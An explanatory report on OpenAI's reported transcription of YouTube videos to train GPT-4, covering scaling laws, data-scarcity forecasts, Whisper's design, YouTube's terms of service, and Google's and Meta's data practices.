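# OpenAI's reported transcription of over a million hours of YouTube video to train GPT-4

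## Why AI companies were short of text

In April 2024, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had used Whisper, its speech recognition model, to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube video and had trained its language model GPT-4 on the transcripts, although YouTube's terms of service forbid such use. The investigation, *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for AI* (2024), by Cade Metz and four colleagues, attributed the decision to a shortage of text, reporting that by late 2021 OpenAI had used up the good English text it could find online.

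Terms of service are a contract between a website and its users. Copyright is separate, and in a YouTube video it usually belongs to whoever made the video. US copyright law permits some copying without the owner's consent, under a rule called fair use. Courts judge fair use by four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market. A company could therefore have a good fair use argument against the makers of the videos and still have broken its contract with YouTube.

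### How a model learns, and how much it needs

A language model is a program that predicts text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words; three English words make about four tokens. During training, the model is given a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) to make the token that actually comes next more probable. It repeats this over the whole collection of training data. Researchers call the average prediction error the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

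This process needs no human labeling because the answers are already in the text, so almost any writing can be used. A model that takes only text can't use a recording until it has been transcribed, but recorded speech contains a large amount of language that people never wrote down. According to Metz and colleagues, YouTube was attractive as a source of new conversational text.

In January 2020 a team drawn mostly from OpenAI measured how much difference more text makes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss fell along a smooth curve as model size, data or computing power grew, so long as neither of the other two held it back. For data the curve is

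L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

where D is the number of tokens and D_c is a constant. The exponent is small. Doubling the text lowers the loss by about 6 per cent, and halving the loss would take more than a thousand times as much text. That is a steep price, but a developer could now work it out before paying it.

Kaplan and colleagues advised using additional computing power mainly to train bigger models. For ten times the computing power, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. The Times leaves out this advice when it sums up the work as showing that more data makes a better model, though its summary is fair to the curve. Developers followed the advice. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens. Over the next two years, other laboratories built models up to three times that size on roughly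 the same amount of text.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, overturned the advice in March 2022. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded that when the number of parameters doubles, the number of training tokens should double too. They attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan's team having used a single training schedule for all its models and taken readings partway through, which made shorter runs look worse than they would have been with their own schedules. To test the new rule, DeepMind used as much computing as it had for its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla outperformed both Gopher and GPT-3 on a large range of tasks.

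The resulting rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. By that standard, GPT-3 should have had 3.5 trillion tokens, nearly twelve times what it got. But that ratio is best only if the sole concern is the cost of training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train smaller models on far more text than the rule calls for, because smaller models are cheaper to run once they have users. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on over 200 tokens per parameter.

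The table shows how quickly training sets grew. The figures for GPT-3 and Chinchilla come from Hoffmann and colleagues, and those for Skywork and PaLM 2 come from the Times. The last two figures come from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a paper by the research institute Epoch AI, revised in 2024.

| Model | Developer | Year | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 300 billion |
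| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| Skywork | researchers in China | 2023 | 3.2 trillion |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 2023 | 3.6 trillion |
| DBRX | Databricks | 2024 | 12 trillion |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 2024 | 15 trillion |

OpenAI did not report the size of GPT-4's training set, but Villalobos and colleagues offer an estimate. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model that follows the 20-to-1 rule with a computing budget of C operations will use √(20C/6) tokens. Outside estimates of GPT-4's budget are around 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which gives about 13 trillion tokens. If OpenAI followed the rule, GPT-4's training set would be some forty times the size of GPT-3's.

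### OpenAI in late 2021

OpenAI's researchers had been gathering and cleaning text for years. According to Metz and colleagues, they had collected computer code from the repository GitHub, databases of chess moves, and material on school tests and homework from the study website Quizlet. Eight people with knowledge of the company, none of them authorised to speak publicly, said that OpenAI had used up these supplies by late 2021. Employees then discussed transcribing podcasts, audiobooks and YouTube videos, having AI systems write new training data, and buying start-ups that had collected a lot of text.

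An earlier scaling rule from Kaplan's team was enough to create OpenAI's need for more text. The team had found that a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid a performance penalty, and OpenAI was planning a successor to GPT-3. DeepMind published the Chinchilla result several months after OpenAI began looking for text, so it cannot explain the search unless OpenAI had reached the same conclusion privately, for which there is no evidence here.

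The article also says that OpenAI had "exhausted every reservoir of reputable English-language text on the internet". That can be true only if "reputable" is defined narrowly. Most of the web text that later models used already existed in 2021, and within three years Meta was training on 15 trillion tokens. OpenAI had probably used up the sources it then considered good enough. Researchers had not yet shown that carefully filtered web pages could work as well as books and papers.

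Meta ran into the same problem in early 2023. The evidence here is firmer because the Times obtained recordings of internal meetings. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the vice president in charge of generative AI, told executives that the team had used almost every English-language book, essay, poem and news article available on the internet. Another executive said that only "data volume" kept Meta from matching ChatGPT. Managers considered paying $10 a book for full licensing rights to new titles, and even buying the publisher Simon & Schuster, but thought that negotiating licences with publishers, artists and the news industry would take too long. Privacy law and company policies also kept Meta and Google from using much of what their own users had written.

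### The forecast that text would run out

The Times reported that companies could run through the internet's high-quality data as soon as 2026. That date came from a 2022 Epoch projection that high-quality text would run out "before 2026" and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The projection was already becoming outdated when the Times cited it. Ten days later, Quach (2024), in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, reported that the leader of a Stanford study that included Epoch's projections did not expect the shortage to affect companies until at least the end of the decade.

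Epoch revised its own estimate that June. In a summary also titled *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) explained that the 2022 estimate had counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, assuming that half of such text had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Researchers had since found that well-filtered web text was at least as good as curated text, which made the usable stock five times larger. They had also found that a model could train on the same text several times without much harm, which effectively multiplied the stock by another two to five.

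Epoch's new estimate started from the size of Google's index, roughly 250 billion pages with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 500 trillion tokens. After excluding low-quality text and allowing for training on the same text more than once, Epoch estimated that 300 trillion tokens were usable, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. On the trends of the time, developers would be using all of it between 2026 and 2032, most probably in 2028. If they trained with five times the Chinchilla ratio of text to parameters, the date moved up to 2027, and at a hundred times the ratio it moved up to 2025.

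### What happened instead

Good human text did become scarce, but less severely than the early forecast suggested. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), the limited supply of high-quality internet text held AI back somewhat in 2025, but new techniques kept up the overall pace of progress. Text is also scarcer in some languages than in others. Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of the web's content, according to Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028.

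Some developers that had run out of text paid for more. Fortune (2024) reported that by mid-2024 companies were signing deals for text from Reddit and news publishers. Their spending on outside data has since risen to billions of dollars a year, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, though they spend far more on computing power. Toohey (2026), in *AI companies are buying up old books*, relays a report that buyers take printed books from before 2022 in lots of a thousand to a million, because people wrote them and the web is now full of AI-generated text.

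The larger change is synthetic data, which is text that an AI model generates for training. OpenAI had considered it in 2021 and was still "exploring" it in April 2024, according to a spokesperson's statement in *Longtime AI critic Gary Marcus sees a 'Shakespearean tragedy'* (Confino, 2024). Epoch's researchers called the evidence for it mixed that year. It worked in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer, but they did not know whether it would work for ordinary prose.

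Problems with checkable answers turned out to yield a lot of training data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, the training software rewards the attempts that succeed, and the attempts become training data. *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report by Epoch AI that Google DeepMind commissioned, gives the example of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for which tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems led to trillions of generated tokens. The report says that public human text may still run out before 2030, but it expects data as a whole to last if either synthetic data or images, video and audio prove worth training on.

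For ordinary prose, the method that caught on was rewriting, in which a model recasts a document written by a person, for instance as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calls such rewrites "a standard ingredient" of training sets. In one of its experiments, human text was plentiful and a separate model did the rewriting. At the largest budget, the best training set for general web text was about one-third rewrites. For mathematics and code, rewrites alone did better than the original web text alone, probably because the rewriter had learned from better mathematics and code than that web text contained.

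Their other experiment is closer to OpenAI's position in 2021. They used only 5 billion tokens of human text, and the rewriter was a model the same size as the one being trained, itself trained only on those tokens. For the largest model, training on the original text more than three times made the results worse. Adding rewrites, with no new human text, beat the best result from human text alone at every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, and the leading companies do not publish their recipes, so we can only guess how much the method helps them.

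At a conference in May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said of the internet's usable data, "That will run out". He added that all would be well once models passed a "synthetic data event horizon", the point at which they are able to write good training data. Jeff Clune, a former OpenAI researcher who teaches at the University of British Columbia, compared the data a system needs to a path through the jungle, and told the Times that systems trained only on synthetic data can get lost. This can happen because a model that repeatedly learns from its own output loses the rarer parts of human language and repeats its own mistakes.

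Altman was right on the main point, since the limited supply of human text did not stop the models from improving. The horizon is harder to find in the results, because in the rewriting experiments a model no larger than its successor, and with less training, was already good enough to help. Clune's warning about training only on synthetic data still holds for general text. Forethought reports that purely synthetic training sets often do worse than mixtures that keep some human writing, and Roberts and colleagues also got their best results on general text from a mixture.

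Altman and others also hoped that synthetic data would make developers less dependent on copyrighted work. There is less evidence that it has. When synthetic text is a rewrite of something a person wrote, the developer still needs a copy of the original.

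## What OpenAI is reported to have done

The New York Times published its account on 6 April 2024. Metz and colleagues relied on unnamed sources for what happened inside OpenAI, and the number of sources varies by claim.

| Claim | Sources the Times gives |
|---|---|
| OpenAI made Whisper to transcribe YouTube videos and podcasts | six people |
| Some employees discussed whether this might break YouTube's rules | three people |
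| A team transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube video | apparently the same three |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally helped collect the videos | two of the three |
| OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the transcripts | none stated |

These numbers can't be added together, because the three people may be among the six. Metz and colleagues twice state the most important claim, that GPT-4 drew on the transcripts, as fact without citing a source. They probably heard it from the same people, but a reader can't tell how many of those people knew it first-hand.

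Employees reportedly knew they were in a legal grey area but believed that training on the videos was fair use. That would be a defense against claims by the videos' makers, but not against claims by YouTube.

Brockman is the only member of the transcription team whom the Times names. He is one of six co-authors on OpenAI's Whisper paper and led the team that developed GPT-4, so he was well placed to connect the two projects. The claim that he helped collect videos comes from the two anonymous people. He referred the Times's questions to OpenAI.

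The Times also had a stake in the subject, having sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training chatbots on its articles. The two companies defend that training as fair use. Metz and colleagues disclose the lawsuit, which is a reason to be wary of their framing ("cut corners"). It is a weaker reason to doubt the facts, because OpenAI did not deny them in its published replies and another outlet had reported part of the story before the Times sued.

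### How Whisper works

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built Whisper. The software processes recordings in 30-second segments. It samples the sound 16,000 times a second and measures the sound's strength in each of 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. Each segment becomes a grid of 80 by 3,000 numbers, called a spectrogram.

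Two neural networks then produce the transcript. The encoder converts the spectrogram into a more abstract set of numbers that represents what is in the sound. The decoder uses those numbers to write the transcript one token at a time. It works like any other language model, except that its predictions depend on the sound as well as on the words so far. A few special tokens before the first word identify the language, set the task (transcribing, or translating into English) and switch timestamps on or off. The largest version of Whisper has 1.55 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3.

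To train Whisper, OpenAI collected 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet. About 117,000 of those hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired foreign speech with English text. Earlier collections of transcribed speech were far smaller; one that combined seven existing datasets had 5,140 hours.

Older speech recognition programs produced many of the transcripts on the internet, and Radford and colleagues did not want Whisper to pick up the style of these transcripts, which they call "transcript-ese". They wrote rules to detect machine-made transcripts. For example, a person is very unlikely to type a transcript entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case, and some programs never produce a comma. The researchers also removed duplicates and checked that the text was in the same language as the speech. After training a first model,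 they looked at the sources on which it made the most errors, starting with the largest. They found many partial or misaligned transcripts, along with machine-made captions that their rules had missed, and removed the worst sources.

This filtering may explain why OpenAI built a speech recogniser when YouTube already generated captions automatically. The University of Oulu's *Corpus of North American Spoken English* is a collection of such captions, and its sample lines start in lower case and run on without commas. Radford and colleagues were filtering out that kind of text. Whisper was trained on transcripts with ordinary punctuation and capitals, and it came close to human accuracy, so its output would look much more like something a person had written. None of the people the Times cites gives this as the reason.

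Whisper's transcripts don't mark where one speaker stops and another begins, which is a weakness in a record of conversation. Early versions tended to guess the speaker's name, almost always wrongly, because many of the transcripts they were trained on included names. OpenAI fixed this by training the model further on transcripts without names, and as a result an interview comes out as one stream of text.

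### Did YouTube train Whisper, or did Whisper help train GPT-4?

OpenAI reportedly used the finished Whisper model to transcribe YouTube videos, then trained GPT-4 on the transcripts. A separate claim is that Whisper itself was trained on YouTube videos. Both could be true, but the evidence for them is different.

The earliest report is from June 2023, when Jon Victor wrote in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had "secretly used data" from YouTube to train some of its models. He cited one person with direct knowledge. The quoted sentence does not name the models, so it is consistent with either claim.

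The other evidence that OpenAI trained Whisper on YouTube is circumstantial. Radford and colleagues describe their data as audio "paired with transcripts on the Internet", without naming a website. YouTube would be the obvious place to get it. Victor calls it the biggest single source of audio and transcripts online, and it would be hard to gather 680,000 hours of varied, captioned speech without it.

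The Times article is the evidence for the claim that GPT-4 was trained on Whisper's transcripts. The amounts of audio also differ, with 680,000 hours in the Whisper paper and more than a million in the Times. That makes sense, because Whisper could be trained only on recordings that came with a usable transcript, but once trained it could transcribe any recording. How much the two sets of recordings overlap is unknown.

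The dates are compatible, but the timing is tight. The Times puts the shortage of text in late 2021. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to the system card (a report on a model's risks) that OpenAI published with it. OpenAI released Whisper a month later, in September 2022, and published the paper in December. For the Times account to be right, OpenAI must have had a working version of Whisper well before releasing it, probably by the first half of 2022. This is plausible, because Radford and colleagues mention a prototype model trained on a prototype version of the dataset, and OpenAI would not have needed the final version of Whisper to start transcribing.

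The scale is plausible too, because OpenAI clearly had the means to transcribe a million hours. That is 114 years of continuous video, or 120 million of Whisper's half-minute segments. Transcribing is slower than training in one respect, because the decoder has to produce its tokens one after another. But OpenAI's computers had to process at least 1.4 million hours of audio to train a single Whisper model, which took between two and three passes over the 680,000 hours.

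### How much text is in a million hours

If people in the videos talked the whole time at 150 words a minute, each hour would contain 9,000 words, and a million hours would contain 9 billion words, or about 12 billion tokens.

The assumed rate is slightly high. The Oulu corpus has about 1.29 billion words from 154,041 hours of YouTube video, or 140 words a minute. A larger collection, described in the University of Oulu's *YouTube and transcript files*, has 1.6 billion words from 195,641 hours, or 136 a minute. At those rates, a million hours would contain about 11 billion tokens. The Oulu corpus consists mostly of public meetings, where somebody is nearly always speaking. Videos of music or sport would yield much less text, though a team looking for text would presumably have avoided them. The total could also be higher, because the Times figure is "more than" a million hours and languages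 other than English usually take more tokens per word.

The transcripts' 12 billion tokens equal 4 per cent of the 300 billion OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and 0.9 per cent of the 1.4 trillion used to train Chinchilla. If GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, as outside estimates of its training compute imply, the transcripts made up roughly 0.1 per cent. OpenAI may have used them more than once, as developers often do with text they value, but even five passes would raise the share to only about 0.5 per cent. OpenAI would have needed about 11 million hours of video to supply 1 per cent in a single pass.

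The curve that Kaplan's team fitted in 2020 gives a similarly rough estimate of the effect on the model. Adding 12 billion tokens to GPT-3's training set would lower the loss by about 0.4 per cent, while adding them to 13 trillion tokens would lower it by less than a hundredth of one per cent. The weak point of this estimate is that it treats every token as equally useful, but it does show that volume alone can't explain why OpenAI would take a legal risk for these videos. Either the transcripts were far more useful per token than ordinary web text, or OpenAI's staff expected them to be when they started, with GPT-3's much smaller training set as their point of comparison.

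Speech might be worth more because people explain things aloud that they never write down, such as how to fix a particular tap. They also ask questions, get answers and correct themselves. A model meant for conversation could learn from all of this, and others have since collected transcripts for the same purpose. Makaryan reports in *Transcribing YouTube Videos for LLM Training* that Pleias, a French AI company, has released nearly 30 billion words of YouTube transcripts, which Makaryan describes as copyright-free. That is more than three times as many words as a million hours would contain.

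heise online's *AI companies used subtitles from thousands of YouTube videos for model training* notes that models can learn profanity as well as natural phrasing from subtitles. Salesforce developers found swearing and prejudice about gender and religion in the Pile, a public dataset that includes some YouTube subtitles, though its many other kinds of text could be the source. OpenAI has not published any test of whether transcripts improved GPT-4.

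### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI had declined to describe GPT-4's training data in detail a year before the Times article. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the model was trained on "publicly available data (such as internet data)" and data licensed from other companies. OpenAI withheld further details of "dataset construction", the model's size and the computing power used, citing competition and safety. It made only small exceptions, for data that might have affected test scores. For instance, it disclosed that it had included some of the practice questions for a mathematics test and had accidentally included parts of another test. "Publicly available" data could easily include YouTube videos, which anyone can watch.

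In March 2024, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal asked Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, what data the company had used for Sora, its video generator. Murati answered that it had used publicly available and licensed data. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), a website that follows AI copyright cases, Stern then asked whether that meant videos on YouTube, and Murati replied, "I'm actually not sure about that". She also said she wasn't sure about Facebook and Instagram, and then declined to go into details.

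The interview, which drew a lot of attention, is weak evidence about GPT-4. Stern was asking about a system that learns from video footage, so Murati's answer doesn't indicate whether OpenAI had transcribed the speech in YouTube videos two years earlier. It does show that a senior executive, asked directly about YouTube, would not rule out its use.

When the Times put its findings to OpenAI a few weeks later, the company replied that each of its models "has a unique data set that we curate". In a statement to The Verge, quoted by Telangana Today, it said it used "numerous sources including publicly available data and partnerships for non-public data". Neither statement mentions YouTube or Whisper. OpenAI has been more open about copyright in general. Fortune (2024) reported that the company told the British House of Lords that building its technology without copyrighted data would be "impossible".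 On a help page about how it develops its models, OpenAI writes that all the internet content it uses is "freely and openly accessible".

### Evidence since 2024

OpenAI is not known to have admitted or denied, in court or elsewhere, that it trained GPT-4 on transcripts of YouTube videos. David Millette, who posts videos on YouTube, alleged in a *Class Action Complaint* (2024) that OpenAI had transcribed his videos for training, but his allegation is not evidence that it did.

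The journalist Karen Hao also covers the subject in *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI published in May 2025. She interviewed around 260 people for the book, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. According to a chapter-by-chapter summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, Brockman took charge of GPT-4's data problem, which matches the Times on his role, and OpenAI scraped YouTube "at massive scale". The summary gives no source for this passage. It would be valuable confirmation if Hao relied on her own sources, but she may have drawn on the Times.

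The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticized OpenAI for releasing GPT-5 without a meaningful summary in August 2025, days after the rule took effect. OpenAI has since published several summaries. Two of them, the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (July 2026) and the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), report that each model was trained on more than a million hours each of audio and video. This is the highest band on the official form, so the real amounts could be far larger. OpenAI describes the recordings as publicly available and "represented in part through transcripts".

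So OpenAI now acknowledges the general practice that the Times described in 2024, but only for its recent models. Neither summary covers GPT-4. OpenAI does not identify the recordings or say whether it made the transcripts itself or found them ready-made. In the part of the form for the most important domain names, it lists kinds of website instead, such as "community and general-interest sites".

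California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022, according to CADE's *California implements training data transparency rules for generative AI systems*. That range includes GPT-4, but the law requires only a high-level summary. OpenAI complied with a single short page covering all its systems, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. The company writes there that its datasets contain trillions of tokens of "textual, image, audio, and audiovisual content", some of which may be under copyright, but it doesn't name any model or source. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found OpenAI's and Anthropic's first filings similarly general.

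In December 2025, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, urged California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in a training set, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). People who post videos on YouTube can't learn from any of these documents whether OpenAI transcribed theirs.

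## YouTube's rules and Google's own use of the videos

People who upload videos to YouTube keep the copyright but grant two licences. Under YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2023), the licence to YouTube is worldwide, free of charge and transferable. It lets YouTube copy a video and make new works from it "in connection with the Service" and with the business of YouTube and its affiliates. "YouTube" here means Google LLC, and the affiliates are the other companies in the Alphabet group, so on a plain reading the licence extends well beyond the video site.

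The licence to viewers is much narrower. They may use a video only through YouTube's own features, such as playback or embedding, and they get no right to use it "independent of the Service". Strictly, this clause only limits the licence, although Metz and colleagues describe it as a ban. An AI company can't cite the licence as the creator's permission, but it could still rely on fair use.

YouTube's terms say users may not download, reproduce or "otherwise use" any content unless the service expressly allows it, or they have written permission from YouTube and, where applicable, the rights holders. Users also may not access YouTube by "any automated means (such as robots, botnets or scrapers)". Public search engines that follow YouTube's instructions and anyone with YouTube's written permission are exempt from this second ban. Both bans were already in the terms in April 2021, before OpenAI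 reportedly began transcribing videos.

A million hours of video is too much to collect by hand, so if the Times account is right, OpenAI almost certainly broke YouTube's rule on automated access, unless YouTube had given it permission. Google grants that permission, so whether it may train on the videos itself depends mainly on what creators have licensed to it.

### What YouTube and Google said about OpenAI

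Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, discussed OpenAI's video generator, Sora, with Bloomberg a few days before the Times article appeared. He said that training Sora on YouTube videos would be a "clear violation" of YouTube's terms, but that he didn't know whether OpenAI had done so (Confino, 2024, *OpenAI could be in a 'clear violation' of YouTube's terms of service*). He also said that creators expect others to respect the terms, which do not allow "transcripts or video bits to be downloaded" (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Reportedly Transcribed 1 Million Hours of YouTube Videos to Train GPT-4*).

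Mohan was answering a question about Sora, but the rule he described would also apply to what OpenAI reportedly did for GPT-4. OpenAI would have had to download at least part of each video to transcribe its audio with Whisper.

When the Times presented its findings to Google, spokesman Matt Bryant said the company had no knowledge of OpenAI's practices. He said that Google prohibits "unauthorized scraping or downloading of YouTube content" and acts when it has a clear legal or technical basis. In a further statement, reported by the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua, Bryant said that Google had seen unconfirmed reports about OpenAI. He cited YouTube's terms and its robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what automated visitors should not collect.

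### Google's own transcripts

Five people with knowledge of Google's practices told the Times that Google had also transcribed YouTube videos to get text for its AI models. The million-hour figure for OpenAI apparently came from three people, but the claim about Google is less specific. Metz and colleagues don't say how many hours Google transcribed, when it did so or which models it trained on the text. They add that the practice may have infringed the creators' copyright.

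Two people said that some Google employees knew OpenAI was transcribing YouTube videos but did not try to stop it, because Google had also used transcripts of YouTube videos and a complaint might have caused a public outcry about Google's methods.

This is hard to reconcile with Bryant's denial, but they could both be true if some employees knew something that the company didn't officially know. Google also had at least one public warning, The Information's report of June 2023. Google's reported motive is the weakest part of the story. It rests on two anonymous people, and Metz and colleagues don't say whether the employees who knew had the authority to object on Google's behalf. Google may also have held back for a more ordinary reason, such as lack of proof.

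Google confirmed part of the account to the Times. It said that its models "are trained on some YouTube content" and that its agreements with YouTube creators allowed this. The reply, as the Times reports it, does not mention transcripts.

It is also unclear which agreements Google meant. Mohan had told Bloomberg that Google trained on some videos under contracts with individual creators, and a Google spokesperson repeated this to Confino. Such contracts would cover a limited number of people, who had knowingly signed them. But YouTube's *New tools to protect creators and artists*, a September 2024 blog post, described a much broader practice. In it, the company wrote that it had for many years used uploads to improve its products "across YouTube and Google, including through machine learning and AI applications", consistent with "the terms that creators agree to", which everyone who uploads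 a video accepts.

The Times reported that Google's rules let it use YouTube data to develop features for the video platform, but that it was unclear whether those rules covered a separate commercial service such as a chatbot. Geoffrey Lottenberg, an intellectual property lawyer at Berger Singerman, called Google's language about transcripts vague and said the question was "open to interpretation and could be litigated".

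The wording of the December 2023 licence favors Google because it covers the company's business as well as the video service, and a chatbot is part of that business. A creator could argue that the only purposes the licence spells out are promoting and redistributing YouTube, and that few people who uploaded videos years ago could have expected them to be used to train a chatbot. The licence also can't give Google rights that the uploader never had. Many videos contain music or clips that belong to somebody else, and the terms make the uploader responsible for getting permission to use them.

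### The privacy policy of July 2023

Google also had a lot of unused language in services other than YouTube. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google's researchers and engineers discussed using the billions of words in Google Docs and the company's other free apps. Three people told the Times that privacy restrictions limited what the researchers and engineers could do.

In June 2023 Google's legal department asked the privacy team to draft broader language, according to two members of that team and an internal message the Times saw. One member of the team asked in an internal message, "How broad are we going?" The existing policy allowed Google to use publicly available information to train its "language models" and build features like Google Translate. The new policy replaced "language models" with "A.I. models" and added Bard, then Google's chatbot, and the AI products Google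 sells to other businesses.

The employees said they were told to release the new policy on the Fourth of July weekend, when people's attention would be elsewhere. Google released it on 1 July. In August, two members of the team asked managers whether Google could now use data from the free versions of Docs, Sheets and Slides, and said they got no clear answer.

Bryant told the Times that Google had changed the policy for clarity. He said the company did not train language models on Docs or related apps without users' "explicit permission", which they could give by joining a program for testing experimental features. He also said Google had not begun training on additional types of data "based on this language change".

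The internal message and the change of wording are good evidence that Google wanted more freedom to use people's data, but not that it then trained on anyone's documents. The employees did not know whether it had. Bryant's last statement would still be true if Google had begun using such data earlier or on some other basis. The new policy made little difference for YouTube, because a privacy policy deals with personal information, and permission to copy a video has to come from the copyright licence.

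### Meta's debate

Meta's position was closer to OpenAI's, since it wanted books and articles that belonged to others and had no licence for them. In March and April 2023, some of its business managers, engineers and lawyers met almost daily to discuss the shortage of data. According to recordings of these meetings, Nick Grudin, a vice president, said that OpenAI appeared to be taking copyrighted material and that Meta could follow this "market precedent".

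The phrase has no legal force, and Grudin, an outsider, was inferring what OpenAI had done. He did not mention YouTube in the remarks the Times reports. But his remarks suggest how the practice could spread even if companies knew little about each other's methods.

Meta's executives based their legal argument on a case that Google won in 2015, when a court allowed it to scan books into a searchable database without paying the authors. The court's reasons were that Google showed readers only snippets and used the books for a new purpose. Meta's lawyers thought that training an AI model should be fair use for similar reasons. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot might replace a book rather than help people find it, as a search engine does.

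In the meetings, a lawyer who raised "ethical" concerns about taking artists' work was met with silence, according to the recordings, and at least two employees worried about not paying authors fairly. Meta had already hired contractors in Africa to compile summaries of books. A manager said copyrighted books were included "because we have no way of not collecting that".

### Captions that anyone could download

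The evidence that other companies used YouTube text comes from a public dataset and the companies' own statements, not from anonymous sources. In July 2024, Proof News' *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI* traced a dataset called YouTube Subtitles to 173,536 videos from more than 48,000 channels. The dataset is part of the Pile, a public collection that the nonprofit EleutherAI released in 2020. Apple, Nvidia and Salesforce had described training on the Pile in papers and posts, and Anthropic confirmed that it had used the Pile for its assistant, Claude.

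Sid Black, a founder of EleutherAI, built the dataset with a script that fetched captions the way a viewer's browser does. He chose the videos by running 495 searches, on subjects from "quantum chromodynamics" to "cake recipe". The dataset has 489 million words, some of them translations, or about a twentieth of the words in a million hours of speech. It includes captions from 871 videos by the educational channel Crash Course, two by MrBeast, and more than 12,000 videos that have since disappeared from YouTube. Proof News also found thousands of examples of profanity in the captions, so they were at least one source of the swearing that Salesforce's developers had noticed in the Pile.

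None of the creators Proof News interviewed had known about the dataset. "No one came to me", said David Pakman, a political commentator with nearly 160 videos in it. Abigail Thorn, who makes the channel Philosophy Tube, wrote that the news had made her want to give up writing, and that EleutherAI had sold the data to Apple and others. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in a blog post about the investigation that EleutherAI had been giving the Pile away since 2020. He thought hardly anyone would have objected at that time to researchers sharing captions.

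Anthropic's spokesperson, Jennifer Martinez, argued that "YouTube's terms cover direct use of its platform", and that using the Pile is different. This is a reasonable point about contracts, since a company can download the Pile without visiting YouTube. Copyright is a separate question. The creators' licence to viewers does not extend to copies used away from YouTube, so a company that trains on the captions still needs a fair use argument or some other permission. OpenAI would have more difficulty using Anthropic's defense, because it reportedly collected the videos itself.

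### How YouTube has enforced its rules

Black's script relied on code that Jonas Depoix had written as a student and published on GitHub. "There are many ways in which YouTube could prevent this module from working," Depoix wrote there, adding that YouTube had not done so. More than 2,000 GitHub users had bookmarked or endorsed the code by the time Proof News looked.

Google's public statements about enforcement have been general. A spokesperson, Jack Malon, told Proof News that the company had acted over the years against "abusive, unauthorized scraping", but did not answer questions about AI companies that had trained on the captions. In the September 2024 post, YouTube promised to keep investing in systems that detect scrapers and to block scrapers where necessary. After the Times article came out, Gizmodo noted that Google had not accused OpenAI and had only mentioned unconfirmed reports.

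YouTube can lose a claim under its own contract by waiting too long to sue. One clause preserves the company's rights if it doesn't act at once, but another gives both sides only a year to sue after a claim arises. If the terms in force when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, in August 2022, had the same limit, a contract claim over the transcripts could have expired months before the Times published, unless a court counted the year from when Google found out. Two people say that Google employees knew early, which would make it harder for Google to argue that the year began later.

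### Permission for rivals, and none needed for Google

In December 2024 YouTube introduced a setting that lets creators allow other companies to train on their videos. According to YouTube's *Your content & third-party training*, the setting is off by default, and creators can choose particular companies or allow all of them. Everyone else with rights in the video must also agree. YouTube may then share the video with the company, but it does not arrange payment, and it warns creators that it can't control what the company does afterwards.

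The Decoder's *YouTube's new controls let creators decide if AI can train* lists 17 companies that creators could choose at launch, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple, Meta and Nvidia. The setting gave these companies a legitimate route to the videos but changed nothing for companies that scrape without permission, which YouTube's terms already forbade (Tubefilter, 2024). Creators were offered no money, so it is hard to see why many would turn the setting on.

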